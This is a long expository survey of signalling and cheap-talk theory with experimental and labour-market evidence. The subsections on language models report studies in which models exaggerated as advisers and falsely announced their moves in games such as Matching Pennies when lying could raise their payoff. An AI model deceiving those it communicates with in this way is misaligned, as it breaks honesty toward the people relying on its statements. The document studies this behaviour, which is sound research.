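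Denti's model rules out implausible threats by assuming that observing the sender's signal takes effort. In the equilibrium where everyone eats quiche, the receiver threatens to duel beer drinkers, which requires checking what people have for breakfast. Since nobody drinks beer, checking never changes what the receiver does, and the receiver would do better not to look. But then the receiver could not single out beer drinkers, and surly senders, who prefer beer, would switch to it.

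To see what replaces the quiche equilibrium, suppose that looking at a breakfast reduces the receiver's payoff by 0.01 and that surly senders drink beer. If weak senders ate quiche with probability x, looking would reveal a weak sender in a fraction 0.1x of encounters, so it is worthwhile only if x is at least 0.1. In equilibrium x is 0.1, and the receiver looks half the time, which leaves weak senders indifferent between beer and quiche. If looking reduces the payoff by only 0.001, weak senders eat quiche one time in a hundred. As the reduction approaches zero, behaviour approaches the beer equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects. If the reduction exceeds 0.1, the receiver never looks, and all senders can safely have the breakfast they prefer.

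Wolitzky notes that costly monitoring and the intuitive criterion do not agree in every game. A related approach assumes that receivers observe signals with random error, so that any observation is possible. According to Jeitschko and Normann, such games often have a single, separating equilibrium.

### What people do in the laboratory

In 1992 Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion with a small hiring game. Suehiro (末廣, 2007), in *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化*, a Japanese review of such experiments, gives their payoffs and counts. A third of workers had low ability and the rest high. Each worker chose whether to get an education, and an employer who saw only that choice assigned a managerial or a routine job. Employers did best by giving managerial jobs to able workers and routine jobs to the others. Brandts and Holt ran one game and then another with altered payoffs. The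 workers' payoffs, with a managerial job first and a routine one second, were:

| | Original game | Average | Altered game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, no education | 140, 60 | 100 | 190, 10 | 100 |
| Low ability, education | 100, 20 | 60 | 160, 100 | 130 |
| High ability, no education | 120, 20 | 70 | 160, 160 | 160 |
| High ability, education | 140, 60 | 100 | 190, 10 | 100 |

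Both games have a pooling equilibrium in which everyone gets an education and another in which nobody does. In either equilibrium, the employer gives everyone a managerial job. Only the equilibrium with education satisfies the intuitive criterion. In the original game, education followed by a managerial job made up more than two thirds of play even in the first half of the experiment. In the altered game, no education followed by a managerial job, the outcome that fails the criterion, made up 49 per cent of play in the first half and at least two thirds in the second.

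The averages in the table explain the difference. New players seem to have assumed that the two jobs were equally likely with or without an education. On that assumption, able workers in the original game should get an education and less able ones should not. In the first half, all 40 able workers did, compared with 5 of the 24 less able ones. Employers gave most uneducated workers routine jobs, so less able workers began to get an education too. In the altered game, the same assumption leads able workers to skip education, and 31 of 51 did. Employers learned to favour uneducated workers, and workers of both types moved towards skipping education.

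Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, confirmed that changing payoffs can change how play develops and where it ends without changing the set of equilibria. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* (2000) fitted a learning model to their data and found that their account predicts which way people switch but not how fast.

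Suehiro defends the intuitive criterion by arguing that it applies to beliefs that no experience supports. Employers in the altered game had already seen 31 educated workers in the first half, 11 of them of low ability, and could use that experience later. This defence of the logic is fair, but it leaves little for the criterion to predict, because few real observers see a signal without past experience to draw on.

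Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, which appeared as an article in 1994, compared a whole ladder of refinements. Each of their six main games had two pooling equilibria, one of which passed a stricter test than the other. Players met a new, anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. In the last five rounds, outcomes divided as follows:

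| Stricter test, and the weaker one it refines | Passes the stricter test | Passes only the weaker test | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian, Nash | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion, perfect Bayesian | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity, intuitive criterion | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity (close to D1), divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| NWBR, universal divinity | 20% | 43% | 37% |
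| Stability (stricter still), NWBR | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The intuitive criterion scores 68 per cent against 3 per cent for its rival, but it does less well in the divinity game. Each test in the table includes the ones above it, so both equilibria in that game also pass the intuitive criterion, and together they account for only 53 per cent of play. Banks and colleagues conclude that no refinement predicts well in every game.

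Most of the failures came from senders. Different types often sent different messages when the theory predicted they would send the same one, because each type tended to choose the message from the equilibrium that gave it the higher payoff. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, 90 per cent of one type sent the predicted message but only 50 per cent of the other did. More practice helped in some games. In a 20-round session of that game, every outcome in the last ten rounds matched the criterion. In a similar session for universal divinity, 47 per cent of outcomes still matched the less refined equilibrium, while 23 per cent matched the more refined one.

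Players take longer to settle on an equilibrium in complicated games. Suehiro describes an experiment by Cooper, Garvin and Kagel in which an established firm chose one of seven prices and a rival, unsure of the firm's costs, decided whether to enter the market. The game had seven equilibria, three of which passed the intuitive criterion. Players settled on one of these three, a pooling equilibrium, but only after about 48 rounds.

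Some laboratory evidence also supports the Stiglitz critique. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms knew more than investors about their own value and could burn money to signal it. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier choices.

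### Which equilibria learning algorithms reach

Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, used four learning algorithms in place of people: projected gradient ascent, online mirror ascent, an "optimistic" variant of mirror ascent that anticipates the next step, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Senders and receivers adjusted their strategies to each other in small games with two types, two signals and two responses. They ran each algorithm 50 times from random starting points and 50 times from points near a chosen equilibrium.

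When a game had only one pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises, nearly every run reached it. In a game modelled on Spence's, where pooling and separation are both possible, every algorithm reached an equilibrium, and the starting point determined which one, much as first impressions did for Brandts and Holt's players. Nothing in the algorithms favoured the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects.

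These results fit a theorem in the same paper about *strict* equilibria, in which each player would do worse by switching to any other action. If senders use every signal in a strict equilibrium, two standard kinds of learning rule converge to it from any starting point close enough. Equilibria in which some player is indifferent lack this stability.

The semi-separating equilibrium of the beer-quiche game requires both weak senders and receivers to be indifferent between their actions. If weak senders drink beer slightly too often, receivers duel more, weak senders switch back to quiche, and receivers duel less again. Sahitaj and colleagues tested a reputation game with the same kind of equilibrium. Optimistic mirror ascent reached it in all 100 runs. The other three algorithms never did, and in most of their runs the strategies were still changing when the experiment ended. With four types,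 optimistic mirror ascent was again the only algorithm to succeed, but from nearby starting points it typically took almost 10,000 steps instead of about 40.

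## Reading statements that are free to make

A warranty can identify a good car because honouring one on a bad car would cost the seller too much. Saying that the car is good costs the seller nothing, whether or not it is true. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Cheap talk can still be informative, but only if different types of sender want different responses.

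In Spence's job market, the employer should ignore applicants' free statements about their ability, because every applicant wants the higher wage and would claim to be able. Suppose the employer instead asks whether an applicant is better suited to sales or accounting. Both jobs pay the same, and each applicant values the job that suits them at 3 more than the other, so nobody has a reason to lie. If sales paid 2 more, a natural accountant would still lose 1 by claiming to be a salesperson. If it paid 4 more, everyone would say "sales" and the employer would learn nothing from the answer.

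Lewis's lantern signals are the extreme case, in which both sides always want the same response. Advice is often harder to read because the adviser's interests only partly match the listener's.

### An adviser with a known bias

Crawford and Sobel analysed this kind of partial conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using what economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates it with an adviser to a central bank. The adviser and the bank agree that a weaker economy calls for a larger cut in interest rates, but the adviser always wants a slightly larger cut than the bank.

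In the simplest version, the sender's type t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It stands for the response that would be best for the receiver. The sender sees t and sends any message it likes. The receiver sees only the message and chooses a response a. The payoffs are

U_R = −(a − t)² and U_S = −(a − t − b)².

The receiver therefore wants a to equal t, and the sender wants it to equal t + b. The number b is the sender's *bias*, which both sides know. The message appears in neither formula, which makes it cheap talk. With these payoffs, the receiver's best response to any message is the average value of t among the senders who would send it.

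The sender cannot simply report t in equilibrium. Suppose t is 0.40 and b is 0.05, so the sender wants a response of 0.45. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would say 0.45. If the receiver subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the sender would say 0.50. The sender can offset any fixed subtraction by adding the same amount to its report.

### Why only a few messages survive

Vaguer messages can escape this problem. Suppose two messages lead to responses a and a′, with a the lower of the two, and let x be the type that is indifferent between them. Type x's ideal response, x + b, must lie halfway between a and a′. Senders who choose the lower response all have types of x or less, so their average, which is a, is also at most x. It follows that

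a′ − a = 2b + 2(x − a) ≥ 2b.

Any two responses the sender can bring about are therefore at least 2b apart. With a bias of 0.05, at most eleven responses could fit between 0 and 1, however many words the language has.

The exact number is smaller. In equilibrium the sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals and reveals only which one contains t. The receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval. Let the boundaries be x₀ = 0, x₁, …, x_N = 1. A sender exactly at boundary xⱼ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

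xⱼ + b = ½ × [(xⱼ₋₁ + xⱼ)/2 + (xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ = (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, while a bias of 0.12 allows only two. At a bias of ¼ or more, only one interval remains, so the sender conveys nothing.

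Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions about preferences and priors. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in their proof that such equilibria exist and provides a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### A bias of one twentieth

If b is 1/20, three intervals are possible because 2 × 1/20 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1. Four are not, because 2 × 1/20 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. With three, the first has length (1 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = 2/15. Each later interval is 4b = 3/15 longer than the one before it, so the other lengths are 5/15 and 8/15. The boundaries are therefore 2/15 and 7/15, and the receiver's responses are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

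Sixtieths make the indifference conditions easy to check.

- At the boundary 2/15, the sender's ideal response is 8/60 + 3/60 = 11/60. The responses on offer are 4/60 and 18/60, each 7/60 away.
- At the boundary 7/15, the ideal is 28/60 + 3/60 = 31/60. The responses on offer are 18/60 and 44/60, each 13/60 away.

Senders just below a boundary prefer the lower response and those just above it prefer the higher one, so no sender wants to switch messages. Any words would do, such as "small", "medium" and "large", as long as both sides understand where the boundaries lie.

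The top interval is four times as long as the bottom one. The sender is always tempted to exaggerate t, so a claim that t is high has to be vague to remain credible, while a claim that t is low can be much more precise.

The same bias also allows equilibria with fewer intervals. The table gives each side's average loss, which is its payoff without the minus sign.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's responses | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
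|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

Both sides do best on average with three intervals. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that, under some further assumptions, both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the sender learns t. Once the sender knows t, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer intervals. For example, a sender with t = 0.45 wants a response of 0.5, which it gets in the equilibrium where the sender conveys nothing, but with three intervals it gets 0.3.

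Both would do better still if the sender were completely honest. The receiver would lose nothing, and the sender would lose only b² = 0.0025. The temptation to exaggerate therefore hurts the sender too, and a sender who could commit in advance to telling the truth would gain by doing so.

### Babbling

The one-interval case is a *babbling equilibrium*. The sender says the same thing whatever it knows, and the receiver responds with 0.5 whatever it hears. Neither can gain by changing, because the sender's words have no effect on the response and the receiver learns nothing from them. This is true whatever the size of the bias, so every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

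The refinements for costly signals do not help here, because a babbling sender could pick its words at random and leave no message unused. Sobel describes a test designed for cheap talk, in which a group of types could make a new statement, "my type is in this group". The receiver ought to believe it if exactly the types in the group would gain from having the receiver believe it. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no group could make a credible statement of this kind.

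With a bias of 1/20, babbling fails the test. Suppose a sender announces that t is below 4/15, and the receiver believes it and responds with 2/15. A sender at 4/15 has an ideal response of 19/60, which is 11/60 away from both 2/15 and the babbling response of ½. Every sender below 4/15 therefore gains by making the announcement, and no sender above it does. The two-interval equilibrium also fails. So does the three-interval one, because senders above 34/45 could credibly announce that t is above 34/45. Since the test rejects every equilibrium, an observer can't use it to predict which one to expect, and needs evidence of how the people concerned have used their words before.

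### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a sender can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two kinds. In cheap-talk models the sender can say anything, while in models of *verifiable disclosure*, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, the sender can withhold information but not lie.

Suppose a car's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay the quality they expect. Every seller has a genuine inspection report and can show it or keep quiet. If all sellers kept quiet, every car would sell for 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their reports. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's car to be a 1, 2 or 3 and pay 2 for it, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. The price of a silent seller's car would then fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would disclose. Only sellers with a 1 would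 have no reason to disclose, so buyers would infer that a silent seller's car is a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Unravelling requires buyers to be sure that the seller has a report. If half of sellers have none, whatever the quality of their cars, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad report or no report. In equilibrium, sellers with reports of 1 or 2 stay silent, and buyers pay about 2.57 for a silent seller's car. Sellers with a 3 or better still disclose.

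It also requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller says nothing, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure in a simple laboratory game and asked the players what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

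The failure therefore seems to lie mainly with the receivers. If buyers in the car example paid 2.4 when a seller stayed silent, sellers whose cars were worth 1 or 2 would be right to stay silent, and buyers would pay 2.4 for cars worth 1.5 on average. Feedback helps because buyers who repeatedly learn what silent sellers were hiding have a reason to pay less next time.

### Language models as advisers

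An AI system that gives advice often has information that its user lacks, and its developer may want the user to buy something or keep using the product. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in the Crawford–Sobel game to see how they communicate when their assigned payoff conflicts with the receiver's. Each model read the state t, the bias b and both payoff formulas, then wrote one short message. The receiver was a statistical procedure that used the model's other messages to estimate the average state behind each message.

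The researchers tested eight models. Four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The others were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model faced 200 states at each of five biases. The instructions were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. Including later additions, the researchers collected 39,569 messages. They left Llama out of the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its messages.

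The table shows how much the messages revealed and the most they could reveal in any equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation).

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Revealed in that equilibrium | Revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

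The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every bias above zero they revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They typically added their bias to the state and sent the result, instead of dividing the states into intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

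Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Given this number, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

A model could answer correctly by working out the equilibrium or by applying a familiar formula to the number in the hint. To find out which, the researchers gave a false hint that named two more intervals than the bias allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 often followed the false hint, sending labels such as "Interval 9". Even Gemini's answers may rely on a memorised formula, since the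 one for the boundaries is probably in its training data.

The first analysis of these messages was badly wrong. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 described the seven-interval equilibrium almost perfectly in 80 per cent of its messages, but the statistical receiver model detected only two intervals because the procedure had put interval labels, interval endpoints and plain numbers on a single scale. The researchers found the error by reading the intervals directly from the text. A study that measures honesty through a fitted model of the receiver needs a similar check.

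### Whether an informative adviser is honest

The models' messages revealed nearly everything to the receiver, but they were not necessarily true. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, a typical message would be "0.52", which is false as a statement of the state but accurate as a recommendation of what the sender wants. The number alone doesn't show which is meant. The measure of information doesn't distinguish between them either, because any code that a receiver can learn to undo gets the highest possible score.

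Who loses from an exaggeration depends on whether the receiver corrects for it. At a bias of 0.12, the statistical receiver learned to subtract the 0.12, so it lost almost nothing and the sender lost about b² = 0.0144. A receiver who took the number at face value would have chosen exactly what the sender wanted and lost 0.0144 itself. That is still less than the receiver's average loss of 0.0352 in the two-interval equilibrium. An adviser who exaggerates by a steady, known amount is more useful to a user than one who is strategically vague.

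The experiment also gave the models no reason to be vague. The equilibrium messages are a best response to a receiver who expects them, but this receiver adapted to whatever the model sent. With this receiver and a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss was 0.0144 under full revelation and would have been 0.0496 under the equilibrium messages. In 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, the hint about intervals raised the sender's loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

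Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people also revealed more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, although they communicated less as interests diverged. The benchmark is good evidence that these models do not spontaneously adopt the vagueness of the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, even when some of them can describe that equilibrium. However, it does not show that they would tell the truth when a lie would work.

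### Language models announcing their moves

A lie can work if the listener has yet to act and does not know how to correct for it. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 language models in two-player games where each player chooses action A or B. In the standard version, the model chose its action, then sent a message in its own words to the other player, who chose next. The instructions did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted how often a model announced one action after choosing the other, in 144 trials for each model and condition.

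In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a false announcement could help. In Stag Hunt both players can get their best result together, and in a game called Nihilism every payoff is zero. All 18 models misreported their action in at least some conditions. Compared with Matching Pennies:

- 11 models misreported significantly less often in Nihilism, and 4 did so in Stag Hunt.
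- 11 misreported less often when the other player had already chosen, so that the message could not affect the outcome.
- 8 misreported less often after a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The reminder eliminated false announcements by GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B went on making them fairly often.

After a correction for multiple tests, changing the payoffs had a significant effect in only four models. Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to increase their false announcements more when lying could raise their payoff. The significant rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.59. These are only correlations, and reasoning models also differ from others in how much training they have had.

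The highest rate of false announcements in Matching Pennies was about 50 per cent, which is also what babbling (sending messages unrelated to one's move) would produce. When interests are completely opposed, a message is useless to the opponent only if it is true half the time. A player who always lied would be as informative as one who never did, because the opponent could reverse every announcement. Taylor and Bergen note that this rate matches ideal play but say that it would take much stronger evidence to show that models reason this way.

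Taylor and Bergen call a message deceptive if it is false and would benefit the sender if a trusting listener acted on it. They make no claim about what the models intend, and they did not test whether the messages fooled anyone. In a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, spelling out what the other player knew significantly reduced false announcements in Matching Pennies, so some of the original behaviour may have come from an ambiguous description of the game. Several of the models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, are now old.

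Messages between language models can change behaviour even where, in theory, they should have no effect. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The models switched actions between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Two of the four models accounted for most of the change.

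One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where B gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so a promise to play A should not affect either player's choice in a single round. But messages made the models choose A more often in all four games, by at least 18 percentage points. The messages may have conveyed intentions, but Lorè and colleagues point out that extra text in the prompt can by itself make a model's choices more consistent. So an observer who sees language models cooperate after exchanging messages cannot assume that they believed each other.

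## Checking a signalling explanation against data

Behaviour that fits a signalling model may have another cause. In the education model, graduates earn 2 and everyone else earns 1 because employers use education to identify people who were already more productive. But under *human capital* theory, which holds that study builds productive skill, the same wages would appear if study raised a person's output from 1 to 2. The pay gap therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

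Even a random experiment can fail to settle the matter. If researchers sent randomly chosen people to college, those people would earn more under human capital theory because they had learned something, and under signalling theory because employers would take them for typical graduates. *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of lecture notes on labour economics, goes through several possible tests, and only some of them separate the two accounts:

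| Test | If schooling only builds skill | If schooling only signals ability |
|---|---|---|
| Send random people to college | They earn more | They earn more |
| Measure people's output before and after study | It rises | It stays the same |
| Give a diploma at random to some of a group of equally able people | Pay stays the same | Those with the diploma earn more |
| Make the least able stay at school longer | Abler people do not react | Abler people stay longer too |

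The last row follows from the earlier example with three types, who bought 0, 1 and 3 units of education. Suppose a law requires everyone to have at least half a unit. It binds only type 1, who nets 0.5 instead of 1 and so is more tempted to copy type 2. To remain distinguishable, type 2 now needs 1.5 units and type 3 needs 3.5. If education only built skill, types 2 and 3 would have no reason to change.

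In 1986, Lang and Kropp looked for this ripple effect in American school-leaving laws. Where the law kept 16-year-olds in school, 17- and 18-year-olds also stayed longer, though the law did not bind them. *Signaling and Screening* treats this as weak evidence, because the test assumes that education pays equally well in every state and does not measure whether employers pay for the signal. Handing out diplomas at random would show directly whether they do, and two groups of economists found situations close to random assignment.

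### Equal scores, different certificates

Americans who dropped out of high school can earn a General Educational Development certificate, or GED, by passing five tests. In 1990 the pass mark varied by state. Someone with an average of 46 and a lowest score of 37 would have passed in Arizona but failed in New York, which required at least 40 on every test.

Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, used these differences to compare people with the same scores, only some of whom had the certificate. They took dropouts who sat the tests in 1990, aged 16 to 21, and looked up their 1995 earnings in Social Security records. For white dropouts, one comparison gave these averages in dollars:

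| | More lenient states | New York and Florida | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that pass only in the lenient states | 9,628 | 7,849 | 1,779 |
| Scores that pass in both | 9,981 | 9,676 | 305 |

The bottom row shows how much higher earnings were in the lenient states among people who qualified for the certificate in either place. Subtracting that from the top row gives the value of the certificate, 1,473 dollars (the averages are rounded), or about 19 per cent. A comparison using the most lenient states gave 1,531 dollars. Another gave 907 dollars, or about 10 per cent, but that figure is probably too low because some people in its comparison group later retook the tests and passed.

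Holders might have earned more because the certificate let them attend college and learn more there. Tyler and colleagues estimate that this accounts for less than one percentage point, since the least skilled holders had completed only about a sixth of a year of college by age 28. Tyler and colleagues also find no sign that dropouts moved to states with easier standards.

A harder problem is that able people in lenient states may have done just enough to pass, in which case equal scores did not mean equal skill. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from 1,473 dollars to 1,166, or to 612 on the most pessimistic assumption. The corrected figures have standard errors of around 1,500 dollars, too large to confirm the effect or rule it out. Even the uncorrected estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 140 to 2,800 dollars.

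For minority dropouts, the three comparisons gave −1,357, 231 and −67 dollars, none statistically significant. One possible reason is that many young minority men earned the certificate in prison. Of those who passed in Florida in 1995, 17 per cent did so in prison, compared with 4 per cent of young white men. *Signaling and Screening* adds that some people take the tests because a social programme requires it. If employers cannot tell them from people who chose to take the tests, they can infer less about motivation from the certificate.

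### Just above and just below the pass mark

Some American states require students to pass an exit exam to receive a high school diploma. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) compared the later earnings of students who barely passed with those of students who barely failed. A difference of a point or two on an exam is partly luck, so the two groups should have nearly the same skills. The two groups should also look the same to firms apart from the diploma, as Martorell and Clark (2010) point out in an earlier version of the paper with the same title.

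This method is called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose, with invented figures, that earnings rise by 20 dollars for each extra point on the exam, except at the pass mark, where they jump by 500. The 20 dollars reflects differences between students, and the extra 480 reflects passing. If half of those who barely fail get a diploma later, while everyone who passes gets one, the diploma is worth twice as much, or 960 dollars.

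The researchers found, in Clark's words, "little evidence of diploma signaling effects". That result concerns only the diploma. Employers could still treat years of schooling as a signal, and the comparison might not detect this because students on both sides of the pass mark may have spent the same number of years in school.

### Why the two results differ

A certificate raises someone's pay by the difference between what employers expect people with it and people without it to produce, given everything else employers can see. Suppose dropouts with a GED produce $10,000 worth of work a year on average, and dropouts without one produce $8,500. Someone who produces $9,000 then gains $1,500 a year by barely passing. If students with a diploma produce $12,000 on average and students without one produce $11,800, barely passing raises pay by only $200.

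The findings may differ because the studies compare different groups. Dropouts without a GED include many who never tried for it, and Tyler and colleagues note that GED holders had on average stayed in school longer and had stronger cognitive skills. Students who narrowly fail an exit exam may be much more similar to those who pass. Alternatively, employers may learn enough about these students from other sources.

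The GED also seems to matter only for some of its holders. Murnane, Willett and Tyler found that it was associated with substantially higher earnings at age 27 for dropouts who had very weak skills in tenth grade, but not for those with stronger skills. *The GED*, a review by Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), finds that the certificate has minimal value in the labour market. The comparison between states is compatible with that finding even if it shows a gain, because it covers only people who barely passed.

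The diploma study is also the more reliable test, although it examines a different credential. It compares students on either side of one pass mark, which requires few assumptions. The comparison between states is valid only if nothing else about the lenient states favoured low scorers in particular.

### What employers learn later

Employers who watch someone work no longer have to rely on a certificate. In the invented GED example, the worker who produces 9,000 dollars a year has a starting salary of 10,000 with the certificate or 8,500 without it. If employers correct half of their remaining error each year, the pay gap falls from 1,500 to 750 after one year and 375 after two, whereas a gap caused by a real difference in skill would last.

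A lasting pay gap between graduates and other workers is consistent with signalling, even if employers learn about workers' productivity over time. When education separates the types perfectly, employers' beliefs are right from the start, so they have nothing to correct. Learning should shrink the pay gap only between people who are equally productive but have different credentials.

In the GED study, the certificate's effect on earnings grew over time. In the comparison that gave the 1,473-dollar figure, certificate holders earned less than others with the same scores for the first two years, then earned more. One explanation is that the certificate helps people get jobs that offer training. Tyler and colleagues count any such gains as a return to the signal, but the extra pay would by then reflect real skill, so signalling and skill-building can both affect pay in the same career.

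Quick learning also makes expensive signals harder to explain. In Spence's example, one unit of education was enough to deter imitation. If employers discovered a worker's true productivity halfway through the period the wage covers, an imitator would gain only half as much, and half a unit would be enough.

### When a signal becomes almost free

Another test is whether observers still respond to a signal after its cost falls. If employers value a tailored job application because it took effort, they should stop rewarding it once a machine can write one in seconds, but if they value what it says, they should keep rewarding it.

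*Making Talk Cheap*, by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studies Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job, and used click records to measure how long each worker spent on an application.

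| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | 25.67 dollars | 14.85 dollars |
| Link between time spent and tailoring | Positive | Positive without the platform's AI tool, negative with it |
| Link between tailoring and finishing the job with five stars | Positive | None detected |
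| Link between time spent and finishing the job with five stars | Positive | Positive |

Workers who spent more time on an application still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them by their tailored proposals. Employers could see larger differences between proposals than before, as the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63, but they gave these differences less weight.

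This is what a signalling explanation predicts, but other things changed too. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT appeared, up from 29, and AI may have altered the kinds of work that employers outsource. Cui and colleagues looked at a shorter period on the same platform, from January to September 2023, when such changes had less time to build up. The 52 per cent fall they found in the link between tailoring and callbacks began within a month of the tool's launch. Three further results support a signalling explanation:

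- Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most when they got the tool, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.
- The link weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so they discounted everyone.
- It weakened by 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, compared with 28.5 per cent among the rest.

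GPT-4 came out a month before the tool and may have caused some of the change, but either way, tailoring had become easier.

### Evidence that complicates the account

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines contracts on Upwork, a rival of Freelancer.com. After ChatGPT's release, the skills and experience listed in workers' profiles predicted demand less well in the job categories most exposed to AI, and price predicted it better. Profiles may have become less trustworthy, but clients may also have cared less who did the work because AI could do more of it. On Freelancer.com, the link between reputation and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger and employers' sensitivity to price hardly changed, which suggests that employers still cared about quality and were looking for other signs of it.

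Better writing can also help an applicant without signalling anything. Both Freelancer.com papers cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that corrected jobseekers' writing increased hiring without making employers less satisfied. Clear English may make a good worker easier to recognise. Galdin and Silbert allowed for this by scoring general writing quality and relevance separately from tailoring. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailoring, but not detectably more for general writing quality or relevance.

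*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but that these applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on good letters written by people.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that giving applicants AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether it narrows or widens the gap between strong and weak candidates. On Freelancer.com, better writers spent longer editing the AI's drafts, and the same worker was more likely to win a job when they had edited the draft more. Workers may have edited most when a job already suited them, so this does not show that the editing caused their success.

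### Who lost

Galdin and Silbert use data from before ChatGPT to simulate the market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers who also need high pay lose most, because they cannot compete on price, and employers can learn little about their ability from their reputation. Wages fall by 5 per cent and workers' total gains from the market by 4 per cent. Employers gain slightly, because lower wages more than make up for hiring weaker workers.

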